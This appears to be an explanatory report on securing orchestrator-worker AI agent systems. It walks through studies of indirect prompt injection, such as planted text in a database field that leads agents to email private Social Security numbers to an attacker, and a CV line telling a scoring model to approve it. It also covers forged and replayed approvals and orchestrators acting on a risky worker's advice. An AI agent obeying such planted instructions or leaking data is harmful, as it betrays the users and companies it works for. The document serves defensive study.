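# Security of orchestrator-worker agent systems: privilege separation, forged approvals and replayed messages

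## What is an orchestrator-worker system, and what has to be protected?

In an orchestrator-worker system, one AI agent, the orchestrator, splits a user's task into parts, assigns them to other agents, the workers, and combines their results. Developers use such systems for research, software development, customer support and office work. Their security matters because the agents read text that outsiders may have written and then take actions that are hard to undo, such as sending a file or paying a bill.

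### Agents, tools and the division of work

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that learns from large amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. By itself it only produces text. It affects the world through tools, which are functions that developers connect to it, such as a database query, a web search or an email service. The model writes the name of a tool and the values to pass to it, ordinary software runs the tool, and the result goes into the model's context window, the text it uses to predict the next token. An agent is a model that repeats this cycle until the task is finished. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop".

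Anthropic's *Building effective agents* distinguishes the orchestrator-worker pattern from simpler ways of running models in parallel because the orchestrator works out the subtasks from the request, instead of developers fixing them in advance. *Workflow for orchestration*, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), describes the same arrangement, with a central agent that plans the task and delegates to specialised workers. This flexibility complicates security because nobody has a complete list of the intended actions before the task begins, so nobody can simply check the system's actions against one.

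In Anthropic's Research feature, a lead agent reads the user's query, writes a plan and starts several workers in parallel, giving each its assignment in ordinary text. Anthropic found that each worker needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear limits to its task; with vaguer instructions, workers repeated one another's searches. The workers search, condense their findings and report back, also in ordinary text. The lead agent then either starts more workers or moves on to the final answer.

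Delegating work to separate agents can keep irrelevant material out of an agent's context. Anthropic's *When to use multi-agent systems (and when not to)* gives the example of a customer-support agent that has to look up an order while it diagnoses a technical fault. The order history may add more than 2,000 tokens to the agent's context, most of them irrelevant to the fault, and a model's answers can get worse as its context fills up. A separate worker can read the history and return only the 50 to 100 tokens that matter. Workers can also explore several lines of inquiry at once, and each can have a short list of tools, which helps because a single agent with 20 or more tools often struggles to choose the right one.

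On an internal research test, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4 directing Claude Sonnet 4 workers outperformed Opus 4 alone by 90.2%. Anthropic was testing its own product, using models from 2025, and it also reported that multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many tokens as a chat. Splitting the work often isn't worth it. Anthropic has seen teams spend months on elaborate designs, then get equivalent results by improving the instructions to one agent. For teams that do need several agents, Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) recommends usually starting with the orchestrator pattern, which the company's coding product, Claude Code, uses.

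None of these reasons has to do with security. Developers divide tasks among workers to save context or shorten tool lists, and that division may or may not keep a stranger's text away from the company's bank account. Anthropic notes that if one worker finds something another needs, the information has to travel through the orchestrator. *OMNI-LEAK* (Naik, Culligan and colleagues, 2026), a study from Oxford and Toyota Motor Europe, describes a design in which only the orchestrator has a complete view of the system and the workers are unaware of one another. According to the study, this limits what an attacker can do with one compromised worker, but it also creates a single point of control that has to stay reliable.

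### An office assistant

Suppose a small company uses an assistant whose orchestrator directs four workers: a mail reader, a database worker, a sender and a payments worker. The user asks it to process the week's supplier invoices. The mail reader finds an invoice for $500 and reports the supplier's name, the amount and the account number. The database worker checks that the company placed the order. The orchestrator then proposes the payment, and the system asks the user to approve it, because the company requires a person to agree before any money leaves. If the user agrees, the payments worker pays the $500 and the sender emails the supplier a confirmation.

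| Worker | What it reads | What it can do | Who may have written the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail reader | The user's inbox | Report to the orchestrator | Anyone who knows the address |
| Database worker | Supplier, customer and staff records | Look up and change records | Colleagues, and strangers whose forms or emails fill a field |
| Sender | Drafts from the orchestrator | Send email inside and outside the company | Whoever influenced the draft |
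| Payments worker | Payment instructions | Move company money after approval | Whoever influenced the instruction |

The user writes to the orchestrator directly and has authority over the task. Colleagues write into shared records and send internal mail. They deserve some trust, but a colleague who can edit a supplier's entry doesn't necessarily have the right to order a payment. Strangers send emails and invoices and fill in web forms, and their text can end up in the company's internal records. Naik and colleagues give the example of a customer's complaint that the company's software automatically files in a database, where a worker later reads it. Any text that an outsider may have written is untrusted content, wherever it is stored.

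Payments and outgoing messages are the obvious actions to protect, because money and private data are difficult to get back. Looking up staff salaries does little harm while the answer stays inside the company, but it becomes serious when the same system can also email an outside address. Changes to records deserve more attention than they usually get, because if someone alters a supplier's account number, a payment that the user wanted and approved goes to a thief.

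### Prompt injection

In a prompt injection attack, a language model follows instructions hidden in untrusted content as if its user had given them. The injection is direct when the attacker types into the system, and indirect when the attacker plants text that the system later reads. Strangers cannot type into the office assistant, so they can only inject instructions indirectly. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that asks a model to score job applications. A candidate hides a sentence in a CV telling the model to approve it, and the model may do so.

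In a December 2025 article, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares this problem with SQL injection and explains why the usual defence against SQL injection does not work for this problem. SQL is a language for querying databases, and SQL injection is an old attack on websites in which a visitor types database commands into a field meant for, say, a name. Programmers can prevent it with parameterised queries, which give the database engine the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the engine never treats the text as a command. This works because a database engine handles commands and data differently.

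A language model does not inherently separate instructions from data. It receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the stranger's email as one sequence of tokens, from which it predicts the next token. Developers can put markers around the email, train the model to give priority to its instructions, or scan for suspicious text. David C regards these measures as attempts to overlay a distinction on a technology that lacks it, and he thinks it very possible that nobody will ever eliminate prompt injection the way parameterised queries can eliminate SQL injection. This is an expert's judgement about how models work. Models differ in their resistance, and one of the five that Naik and colleagues tested withstood every attack they tried. But failed attacks on a particular model don't provide enough assurance for a system that pays bills.

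The problem is harder to see when there are several agents. In the office assistant, a stranger's email goes to the mail reader, and the orchestrator sees only the mail reader's report. If the report includes the planted instruction, the orchestrator receives it from one of its own workers. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, assume this kind of attacker, who controls some of the content an agent processes but none of the agents. They found that agents could not reliably distinguish injected instructions from genuine messages between agents, because both arrived through the same text channel. A steered orchestrator is one whose choices are influenced by injected instructions. It may look entirely normal and still give the user a sensible answer to the original request.

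### The confused deputy

Long before language models, security engineers called part of this problem the confused deputy. A confused deputy is a program induced to use its legitimate authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority. Hardy (1988) introduced the idea in *The Confused Deputy* with a story he described as nearly true, from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

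Tymshare had a compiler that recorded statistics about its own use in a file in its home directory, so the engineers gave it permission to write files there. Users could also tell the compiler where to put optional debugging output. The company's billing file was in the same directory, and one user learned its name and gave it as the place for the debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, and the billing information was lost.

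Hardy traced the loss to the compiler's use of authority from both the user who started it and the engineers who installed it, with no break-in involved. The compiler had no way to indicate which authority applied to a given file. The engineers first added a system call for switching between the two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred to use capabilities, which are objects that both identify a file and carry permission to write to it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, but a user with no right to the billing file would not have a capability for that file to give.

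The payments worker is in the same position as the compiler. It has authority over the company's account and takes instructions from the orchestrator. A stranger has no such authority, but can send an email that steers the orchestrator into telling the worker to pay. If the worker checks only that the instruction came from the orchestrator, the instruction will pass the check.

David C argues that the language-model version is worse because engineers can repair a classical confused deputy, whereas a model is "inherently confusable". The difference seems real, since Hardy's compiler received a file name from one identifiable person, and engineers could attach that person's permission to it. An orchestrator bases its decision on a context that mixes text from the user, colleagues and strangers, and nothing in the decision shows whose text produced it. David C therefore advises developers to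 assume that an attacker has direct access to every tool the model can call, and to limit the damage with safeguards that do not depend on a model. He also cites a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's.

Applied strictly, the rule would stop the office assistant from doing its job. After reading a supplier's invoice, the orchestrator would have only the supplier's privileges, which don't include making payments. One option is to avoid such tasks. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), in guidance prepared with international partners, recommends that organisations limit agents to low-risk work and deploy them in stages. The alternative is privilege separation, which means dividing the system so that the part exposed to outsiders lacks the permissions an attacker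 wants.

### Four tools from cryptography

Dividing the system helps only if its parts can check what they receive from one another. Engineers use a few standard mechanisms for this.

A digest is a short value computed from data, and it changes when the data change. If someone alters one digit of the account number in the $500 payment order, the new order has a different digest.

A digital signature is a value that only the holder of a private key can compute from a message. Anyone with the matching public key can check it.

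A shared-key authentication code does a similar job with one secret key that the sender and receiver both hold. It is quick to compute, but either party could have produced it, so an outsider can't tell from the code which of them did.

A nonce is a value that a sender includes in only one message, so that the receiver can recognise a copy of that message. The receiver has to remember the nonces it has accepted, or it will mistake the copy for a new message.

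Suppose the office assistant uses a shared-key code, so the system that records the user's approvals shares a key with the payments worker. An attacker who takes over the worker's software and obtains the key can then forge approvals. If the system used signatures instead, the worker would hold only a public key for checking approvals, which an attacker couldn't use to forge them.

### Influence, impersonation and approval

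Whether the $500 goes where the user wants depends on who can influence the orchestrator, who can speak in its name, and who can produce or reuse an approval. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked the public versions of these questions in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They asked how to limit the effects of prompt injection after it happens, how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action, and how to tie an agent's identity to that of the human who authorises it. None of their questions deals directly with someone reusing an approval.

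Anyone whose text reaches the orchestrator, directly or inside a worker's report, can influence it. Signatures don't prevent this. If a stranger's email steers the orchestrator into ordering a payment, the order still comes from the orchestrator, so the orchestrator's software signs it properly and the payments worker finds the signature valid.

Impersonating the orchestrator is a different attack, and it can succeed even when the orchestrator is working correctly. An attacker might plant text in a database field that imitates an instruction from the orchestrator, and a worker that judges instructions by how they look may obey it. Signatures help against this. Paul and Nandy tested signed messages in a six-agent system running on models from 2024. When they added the signatures, the success rate of injection through messages between agents fell from 31% to 2.8%, while injection through tool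 outputs stayed at 43%.

An approval is a decision, by a person or an automated approver, that lets one proposed action run. If the payments worker accepts a line of text as proof that the user agreed, any agent that can write to the worker can forge an approval. If the system records the user's decision but not the payee and amount, an attacker can attach that record to another payment. An approval can also be reused without an attacker, even when every message is genuine. Suppose the user approves the $500 payment and the payments worker makes it, but the bank's confirmation is lost on the way back. The orchestrator receives no result, so it sends the instruction again with the same approval, and the supplier receives $1,000 in total.

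## What happens when injected text steers the orchestrator?

An attacker who steers the orchestrator can use workers they could never address directly. In the office assistant, a stranger can get text to the mail reader but cannot reach the sender or the payments worker. The orchestrator routinely reaches all three.

### What the attacker gains

An attacker who steers the orchestrator can choose which workers act. If the user asks only for a list of the week's invoices, the orchestrator needs just the mail reader, but an instruction hidden in one invoice could lead it to call the payments worker too. This can happen even when every worker functions correctly. Security researchers call the attack control-flow hijacking, where control flow means the order in which the parts of a program run.

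The attacker can also move data from one worker to another. The database worker can read staff salaries but can't send email, and the sender can email anyone but can't read the staff records. The orchestrator reads the database worker's reports and writes the sender's assignments, so the attacker can make it copy the salaries from a report into an assignment.

When injected text in a stranger's email steers the orchestrator, the orchestrator restates the attacker's request in its own words and assigns it to the sending worker. That worker never sees the email, so it has no reason to treat the assignment with more suspicion than any other.

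Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025) gave an early demonstration in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*. They put hostile text into material that agents routinely read, such as web pages and files, and multi-agent systems running on GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 models executed the attacker's code. In one version, a worker that only read files passed a forged error message to the orchestrator, which trusted it more because it came from a worker. Triedman and colleagues call this laundering. The security firm Trail of Bits published further demonstrations in *Hijacking multi-agent systems in your PajaMAS* (2025). Jha, Triedman and colleagues then examined defences and how to repair them in *Breaking and Fixing Defenses against Control Flow Hijacking in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026).

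### A leak through three agents

Naik and colleagues studied data theft rather than code execution, and they included access control, a protection that many earlier experiments had left out. Their attack, OMNI-LEAK, uses one piece of planted text to get private records sent to the attacker's inbox.

The system had an orchestrator and two workers. The SQL worker turned questions into database queries and reported the answers, and the notification worker wrote and sent emails. The database had a public table of employees and their departments, and a private table of their Social Security numbers. The SQL worker's access depended on the user's privileges. If the user lacked the necessary privileges, the worker could not read the private table or even learn that it existed. An attacker who just logged in and asked for the numbers would fail, however persuasive the request.

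So the attacker waits for a privileged user to log in. The planted text sits in a field of the public table that should hold a department's name. The user asks an innocent question, perhaps which department a colleague works in. The SQL worker reads the field and follows the planted text as an instruction. It opens the private table, which the user's privileges allow, and sends the orchestrator a report containing the Social Security numbers and a request to send them to an outside address. The orchestrator turns the request into an assignment for the notification worker, which sends the email.

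The access control worked as designed. It confirmed that the current user could read the private table, but it could not check whether the user wanted the table read, so the SQL worker became a confused deputy. No control limited the notification worker, which could write to any address the orchestrator gave it. The system also did not record that the numbers came from a private table or who was allowed to receive them. Naik and colleagues recommend cleaning and monitoring whatever enters the database, monitoring every step between agents, and alerting a person to suspicious activity, but they did not test any of these measures.

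### How often the attack worked

Naik and colleagues wrote ten attacks, each with one version for an attacker who knew the database's layout, including the name of the private table, and one for an attacker who didn't. They ran every attack against databases with 5, 20 and 100 rows per table while a user asked one of five harmless questions. They repeated each combination ten times, for a total of 3,000 runs on each of five models. They counted a run as a success only if the right numbers arrived at the right address.

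The main measure is the expected number of user queries per successful attack, which is the number of runs divided by the number of successes, rounded up. A figure of 20 means about one query in 20 leaked the data. The ranges in the table below cover the three database sizes, and each underlying figure comes from 500 runs.

| Model | Queries per success, attacker knew the layout | Queries per success, attacker did not |
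|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 4 to 6 | 7 to 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9 to 17 | 14 to 20 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17 to 23 | 34 to 56 |
| o4-mini | 500 with the smallest database, otherwise no success | No success |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | No success | No success |

A few of these figures differ between the study's tables. The largest difference is for Gemini 2.5 Flash with the smallest database and a known layout, where another table gives 33 queries instead of 17. If 33 is correct, GPT-4.1, at 23, would be easier to attack in that condition. The size of the database made no consistent difference. Naik and colleagues conclude that hiding the layout adds little protection, which seems right for Gemini 2.5 Flash. It gave GPT-4.1 some protection, roughly doubling the number of queries an attacker needed and tripling it with the largest database, though 56 queries is still not many for a busy office.

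They also point out that in a company of 100 people, even a rate of 1 in 500 could leak data within five days. This assumes that each person makes one query a day and that every query reaches the planted text. All five of their test questions were about departments, which led the SQL worker towards the poisoned field, but many questions in a real company would not. However, the averages also include attacks that hardly ever worked, which a real attacker would presumably drop. An attack that combined several kinds of persuasion succeeded against GPT-4.1 about once in 10 to 17 runs, even without knowledge of the layout.

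The user might not notice the attack. With planted text in the database, the models still answered the user's question correctly in about 62% to 95% of runs, compared with 92% to 100% without it. These figures include runs where the attack failed, so they don't show how often a theft and a correct answer occurred in the same run.

Claude Sonnet 4's clean record depended on the attacker's goal. In a variant without a notification worker, the attacker tried to get the private numbers copied into the public table, and Sonnet 4 complied about once in 9 to 15 runs if the attacker knew the layout. In the email version, the same model had often identified the planted text as malicious and told the user so. Naik and colleagues hypothesize that its training against phishing made it wary of suspicious email addresses. Testing on email alone would have overstated the model's resistance to these attacks.

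### When a weaker worker reads for a stronger orchestrator

Developers often pair a capable orchestrator with cheaper workers, as Anthropic did when it had Claude Opus 4 direct Sonnet 4 workers. Naik and colleagues tested this arrangement with their most resistant model, Claude Sonnet 4, directing workers that ran on their least resistant, GPT-4.1 mini. The attack succeeded about once in 6 to 16 runs, not much less often than with GPT-4.1 mini in every role. When GPT-4.1 mini directed Claude Sonnet 4 workers instead, the attack never succeeded in four of six conditions, and in the worst condition it succeeded about once in 84 runs.

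Naik and colleagues attribute this to the weaker model, the SQL worker, which paraphrased the planted instruction in its report and so removed the signs that might have alerted Sonnet 4. Sonnet 4 could recognise the planted text when it read the database itself, but as orchestrator it saw only a request from one of its own workers. This was a small side experiment with one pair of models, so by itself it can't establish how general the effect is.

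In a workshop paper, *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, Wang and Mannby (2026) found a related effect in some of the stronger models that have since replaced those of 2025. They used two commercial coding products, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, with Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol as orchestrators. The task was to answer questions about 180 invented facts from a store of files. Among the genuine files, the researchers planted forged records that contained false information but no instructions. Each forgery was presented as a correction to another record, but a careful reader could notice that it was older than that record and lacked a line that every genuine record had. The table shows the number of wrong answers out of 180 for the cases where they ran every comparison.

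| Product and forgery | Orchestrator reads the files | Cheaper model reads them alone | Orchestrator relies on the cheaper model | Orchestrator relies on a model of its own tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, one false annotation | 1 | 22 | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Code, several forged documents | 1 | 136 | 75 | 0 |
| Codex, one false annotation | 0 | 58 | 44 | 1 |

An orchestrator with an equally capable worker made almost no mistakes, so delegation alone did little harm. The errors came from using a cheaper, weaker worker. In Claude Code, Opus 5 noticed the missing line every time it opened the forged file itself, but when the cheaper worker summarized the several-document forgery, it reported the problem in only 96 of 180 cases. Those omissions don't fully explain the errors, because the orchestrator still accepted the false answer in 21 of the 96 cases where the worker did report the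 problem. The orchestrator also took about half as many steps when it delegated. Wang and Mannby suspect, but have not tested, that delegating removed the occasion to check.

The paper's title is a little too strong, because a cheap worker makes matters worse only where the orchestrator would have caught the forgery itself. With several forged documents, the combined system made far fewer mistakes than the weaker model alone. Some forgeries also fooled the orchestrator when it read the files itself. GPT-5.6 Sol accepted a false correction notice in 172 of 180 cases, and Opus 5 accepted a version without the clues in 175.

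Wang and Mannby gave models the same false report through different channels. The models adopted it in 102 of 120 trials when it arrived as a worker's result and in 18 of 39 when it arrived as a message from a peer. The difference supports the idea that models' trust in a text depends partly on the channel that delivers it.

### Planted instructions and newer models

Wang and Mannby also tried planting an open instruction, the form that OMNI-LEAK used, and the models resisted it everywhere they tested it. Two larger tests of prompt injection were less encouraging. In one of them, *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of agents under indirect injection, an AI judge found that attacks compromised 19.6% of runs on average. Newer models were not consistently safer. GPT-5 was compromised in 26.3% of runs, GPT-5.4 in 12.6%, and the much smaller GPT-5 Nano in 8.4%.

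The other test was a public competition. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports that 464 participants made over 271,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. An attempt counted as a success only if the attacker both caused the harmful action and concealed it. The participants could see the full conversation, which outsiders usually can't. Robustness depended more on the model family and its training than on raw capability, so developers can't assume that a more capable model will solve the problem. The competition covered agents that use tools, write code or operate a computer. Its results don't show how often an injection passes from a worker to an orchestrator, but they are relevant to the first step of such an attack, in which an agent reads planted text and obeys it.

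### Fourteen ways in

OMNI-LEAK follows a single path. Paul and Nandy, whose study appeared at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, tried to list the paths systematically and found 14, in four categories. In their test system, which analysed financial documents, an orchestrator directed five workers that retrieved company filings, ran calculations, analysed the results, checked them against regulations and wrote the output.

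| Where the attack enters | Paths tested | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The user's own input | 3 | 19% |
| Documents and other tool outputs | 4 | 43% |
| Messages between agents | 4 | 31% |
| The orchestrator's coordination of the work | 3 | 28% |

The last category comes closest to what a steered orchestrator could do. In 32% of attempts, an attack got the orchestrator to send work to the wrong worker. For instance, the orchestrator gave a task with regulatory implications to the worker that ran calculations, which had no compliance rules. Other attacks corrupted how the orchestrator combined its workers' results (28%) or stopped it from ending a compromised task (24%). The orchestrator was a target on more than half of the 14 paths.

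Paul and Nandy open with a case in which the compliance worker reads a tool's reply containing an instruction to approve everything. The worker passes on an approval that is only text, and the orchestrator forwards it without checking again because it trusts the compliance worker.

These rates are probably high for their time. Paul and Nandy wrote 50 attack texts for each path, revised the ones that failed, and tested them on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, all from 2024. For each path they reported the result from whichever model did worst, so the figures may come from different models. They then added signed messages, filters between agents, limits on each worker's tools, and a traffic monitor. With all four defences in place, they report an overall attack success rate of 4.2%, down from 31.2%, although their figures for the four categories average about 3.2%.

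A steered orchestrator can do harm even when every agent stays within its tool limits. When those limits were the only defense, no agent could call a tool outside its role, but injection through messages still succeeded 31% of the time, and the success rate of attacks on the orchestrator's coordination fell only from 28% to 16%. An attacker doesn't need the mail reader to make a payment if the orchestrator can ask the payments worker to do it. The benefit of separating agents that read from agents that act therefore depends on what can pass between them.

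### Which worker does the orchestrator believe?

When workers disagree, the orchestrator has to decide whose report to follow, and it may have little more than a label to judge them by. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, tested what happens when the label is false. In each of 1,890 tasks, an orchestrator had four workers and a job with a hidden danger, such as running a disk-cleaning tool that deletes too much. The researchers gave one worker a risky goal and left the other three on the user's side. They varied what the orchestrator could see about the workers, which might be a worker's model name, whether that model was a top or a cheaper one, or whether it belonged to the same family as the orchestrator's own model. They tested eight orchestrators, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, in three harnesses (the software that runs the agents and carries their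 messages).

The orchestrator obtained the risky worker's response in 25.9% of tasks when the family labels were truthful and in 74.6% when they were reversed. The share of tasks in which that response governed the system's action rose less, from 18.1% to 25.3%. These differences may not come from the labels alone, because in the examples that Mao and colleagues print, the set of models behind the labels changes along with the labels.

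More troubling, the orchestrators still acted on the risky response in 72.0% of cases where another worker's evidence contradicted it, averaged over 16 combinations of orchestrator and harness. In one harness, the rate was 48.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 92.0% for Kimi K3. These percentages cover only the minority of runs in which a contradiction reached the orchestrator. When the orchestrator could choose how many workers to consult, 73.2% of tasks produced no contradicting evidence. A high percentage also doesn't necessarily mean more damage, since Kimi K3 had the lowest score for final harm in that same harness.

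When all four workers replied, the risk spread in 13.4% of tasks if a correction came before the first action and in 56.5% if it came afterwards. Once a dangerous action had finished, the system recovered from the harm in only 3.9% of cases. A check on the office assistant's payments is therefore much more useful before the money moves than in the next morning's report.

Mao and colleagues tried proving to one orchestrator, MiniMax-M3, that the labels were genuine, and the score for final harm rose in all three harnesses, though barely in one. Proof of identity can make an orchestrator trust a worker more, but a worker with a genuine label may still have read a malicious page. Hiding the labels worked better, improving 20 of 24 measures, yet final harm still rose slightly in two of the three harnesses. The study is also limited because the researchers gave the risky worker its goal themselves,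 so they measured what happens after a worker goes wrong, not how easily an attacker can cause that. The scores also came from another AI model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which agreed reasonably well with human experts on a sample of 96.

### What a commercial product's settings prevented

All of these systems were experiments or ran under experimental conditions, whereas a finished service may come with protections. Amazon Bedrock Agents is an AWS service on which customers can build an orchestrator, called a supervisor, and its workers. In *When an Attacker Meets a Group of Agents* (April 2026), security researchers at Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 attacked a demonstration application on Bedrock with a supervisor and three workers, which forecast energy use, advised on solar panels and managed peak demand.

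The attacker in this study was an ordinary user typing into the chat window, so the injection was direct. Unit 42 identified the application's workers, got the supervisor to pass instructions unchanged to a chosen worker, and extracted descriptions of the workers' instructions and tools. In the most serious case, the solar-panel worker opened a support ticket with a refund and free credits for the attacker, although it was supposed to open tickets only for faults it couldn't resolve automatically. Nothing blocked the ticket because the worker had permission to open it and the request came from the supervisor.

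Unit 42 had switched off two of the product's protections: a step that screens the user's input before the agents see it, and a filter that looks for prompt attacks. When the researchers turned on the filter, it stopped every attack in the study. They found no flaw in Bedrock itself. Customers should check whether the filter is on, because this application's security depended on it. The result is weaker evidence about planted text, which would reach the agents through a document or a database instead of the chat window. Unit 42 also does not report attacks redesigned to get past the filter, and its parent company sells competing protection.

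### Do more agents mean more risk?

An additional agent does not necessarily give an attacker one more thing to exploit. Naik and colleagues compared four setups, starting with the SQL worker alone and adding agents step by step. The last setup also had one worker for writing reports and one for scheduling meetings. The figures below show queries per success with the middle-sized database, when the attacker didn't know its layout.

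| Model | SQL worker alone | Orchestrator and SQL worker | Notification worker added | Two more workers added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 25 | 10 | 7 | 6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 250 | 46 | 34 | 28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 41 | 20 | 42 |
| o4-mini | 250 | 500 | No success | No success |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | No success | 450 | No success | No success |

For the two GPT-4.1 models, every addition made the attack easier. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, adding an orchestrator and adding the last two workers each made the attack harder. The figures in the hundreds are each based on only one or two successes, so they are weak evidence.

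The setups also differ in the attack's goal. The first two had no notification worker to send an email, so the attack tried to copy the private data into the public table instead. Comparing either of them with a later setup therefore mixes the effect of an extra agent with the effect of a different goal, and Claude Sonnet 4 responded very differently to the two goals. The goal stays the same only between the first and second setups and between the third and fourth.

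A new worker's permissions probably matter more than the increase in the number of workers. The notification worker gave the system a way to send data out. The report and scheduling workers did not, so there was little reason to expect them to help an attacker steal data. In the office assistant, a second mail reader would give strangers another inbox through which to reach the orchestrator, while a second payments worker with its own bank account would increase the amount they could steal.

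Extra workers can also correct one another to some extent. In tests by Mao and colleagues, the orchestrator adopted unsafe advice in 33.5% of cases when it consulted all four workers, down from 63.8%. But consulting them all took only five percentage points off the share of cases in which the risk spread, partly because the additional responses supported the risky worker more often than they contradicted it.

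## How much does it help to let one agent read and another act?

The principle of least privilege, used in security engineering since the 1970s, holds that every program and user should have only the permissions their job requires, which limits the damage when something goes wrong. The office assistant's mail reader needs only to open the inbox and report what it finds. If it can also send email, anyone who gets it to follow planted instructions can send email too.

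Another principle from the same period, separation of privilege, requires two keys for a sensitive action, so that no single mistake or deception is enough to trigger it. A bank's safe-deposit box works this way, and so do the office assistant's payments, which need both an instruction from the orchestrator and the user's approval. Privilege separation is a different idea, despite the similar name.

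Least privilege can't stop every attack, because the permissions a program needs may be all an attacker wants. OMNI-LEAK stole records that the user was allowed to read. Privilege separation addresses this by withholding those permissions from the part of the program that outsiders can reach.

### How OpenSSH contains a break-in

OpenSSH is a program for logging in to a computer over a network. Its server used to handle each connection in a process with superuser privileges, which give complete control of the machine. The process needed them for only a few operations, but a programming error anywhere in it could give the machine to a stranger who had not even logged in. Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003), in *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, divided this process in two. A small privileged part, the monitor, waits for requests, while an unprivileged child process handles everything that arrives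 from the network. The child cannot read the computer's files, so it has to ask the monitor for help at several points in a login:

1. The child and the user's computer agree on encryption keys. To prove the server's identity, the child sends the monitor a digest of the exchange, and the monitor signs it. The private key never leaves the monitor.
2. The child passes on the user's name, and the monitor replies whether that user may log in.
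3. The child passes on the password. The monitor checks it against the password database and replies yes or no.
4. If the password is correct, the child hands over the state of the session and exits. The monitor starts a new child that has the user's own permissions and no others.

The monitor accepts only the requests that belong to the current stage. It won't check a password before the key exchange is complete, for example, and it shuts down if it receives a request out of place. An attacker who takes over the first child therefore controls a process that can make a handful of requests in a fixed order.

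After the change, about two thirds of the code ran without special privileges, including code from outside libraries. Provos and colleagues reviewed several flaws that had given attackers superuser control and concluded that the split would have contained them. One was in a compression library, so an audit of OpenSSH's own code could not have found it. Logging in took almost exactly as long as before. A captured child process could still use up the computer's resources, connect to other machines on the local network, or send malformed requests in the hope of finding an error in the monitor. OpenSSH has since made privilege separation mandatory.

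### Dividing the office assistant

The mail reader corresponds to OpenSSH's exposed child process, and the monitor corresponds more closely to a gateway than to the orchestrator. A gateway is software outside the agents' control that every consequential tool call must pass through. The orchestrator resembles the monitor in that it receives the reader's reports and decides what happens next, but it is a language model reading ordinary text, so persuasive wording can influence it. The monitor is conventional software that checks each request against a list, however the request is worded.

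| | OpenSSH | Office assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Part exposed to strangers | Child process | Mail reader |
| Part that guards the permissions | Monitor | Gateway in front of the sender and the payments worker |
| What the exposed part may pass on | A few fixed requests, depending on the stage | A report, preferably with fixed fields |
| Secret it never holds | Private signing key | Login for the company's bank account |

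Developers have to divide tools, credentials and memory among the workers. Tools are the simplest to divide. A worker that reads mail may be manipulated into requesting that an email be sent, but the request has no effect if the worker's software has no tool for sending email.

Separate tool lists provide little protection if the workers share credentials. If the mail reader logs in to the mail server with an account that can also send, an attacker who finds a flaw in the reader's software can send email through that account, even if the reader's tool list has no send tool. The reader should have a read-only login, and only the payments worker's software should hold the bank login. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) adds that permissions should shrink or end when the task does, so the payments worker would have access to the bank account only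 while there are invoices to pay.

Shared memory is easier to overlook. If all four workers write to one shared conversation, a stranger's email reaches the payments worker no matter which worker opened it. The same survey describes an attack in which one malicious tool corrupted the results of others through a shared context, with a reported vulnerability rate of 75%. *AgentSys* (2026) avoids this by having each worker handle untrusted content in its own context, then discarding that context and keeping only the value the worker returns.

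Keeping memories separate can make workers less useful to one another. In *CoMemBench* (2026), a benchmark of shared memory, giving workers one another's full context raised the success rate on programming tasks from 0% to 16% but lowered an isolation score from 89.4 to 71.9. On retrieval tasks, the isolation score rose from 60.9 to 80.6, so sharing more doesn't always reduce isolation by this measure. The scores don't measure how often an attack would succeed.

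### The OpenClaw experiment

*Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (Cheng and Tsao, 2026), from a laboratory of the security company Trend Micro, measures how much splitting reading and acting between agents helps against prompt injection. OpenClaw is an open-source platform for agents with many tools. The attacks came from a public challenge, described in *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025), in which participants tried to make an email assistant send messages that its user had not requested.

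The challenge produced 461,640 submissions. Cheng and Tsao took 22,899 distinct texts that had succeeded in its first phase and tried them on a single GPT-5 mini agent that could both read and send email. Only 649 (2.83%) worked, and the researchers used those to compare defences.

In the two-agent version, a reader agent opened the emails and could only store a summary. An actor agent could fetch the summary and send email, but never saw the original emails. The researchers separately tried structured output, in which an agent fills in named fields instead of writing freely. The fields were the sender, the subject, a summary of the body and any action items.

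| Setup | Successful attacks out of 649 | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 649 | 100% |
| One agent with structured output | 92 | 14.18% |
| Two agents | 2 | 0.31% |
| Two agents with structured output | 0 | 0% |

With structured output alone, a single agent still read the attacker's text and had the send tool. This defense did worst when the attacker wanted a budget figure from the user's mail, failing in 49 of 173 attempts. Both two-agent versions stopped all 173 attempts.

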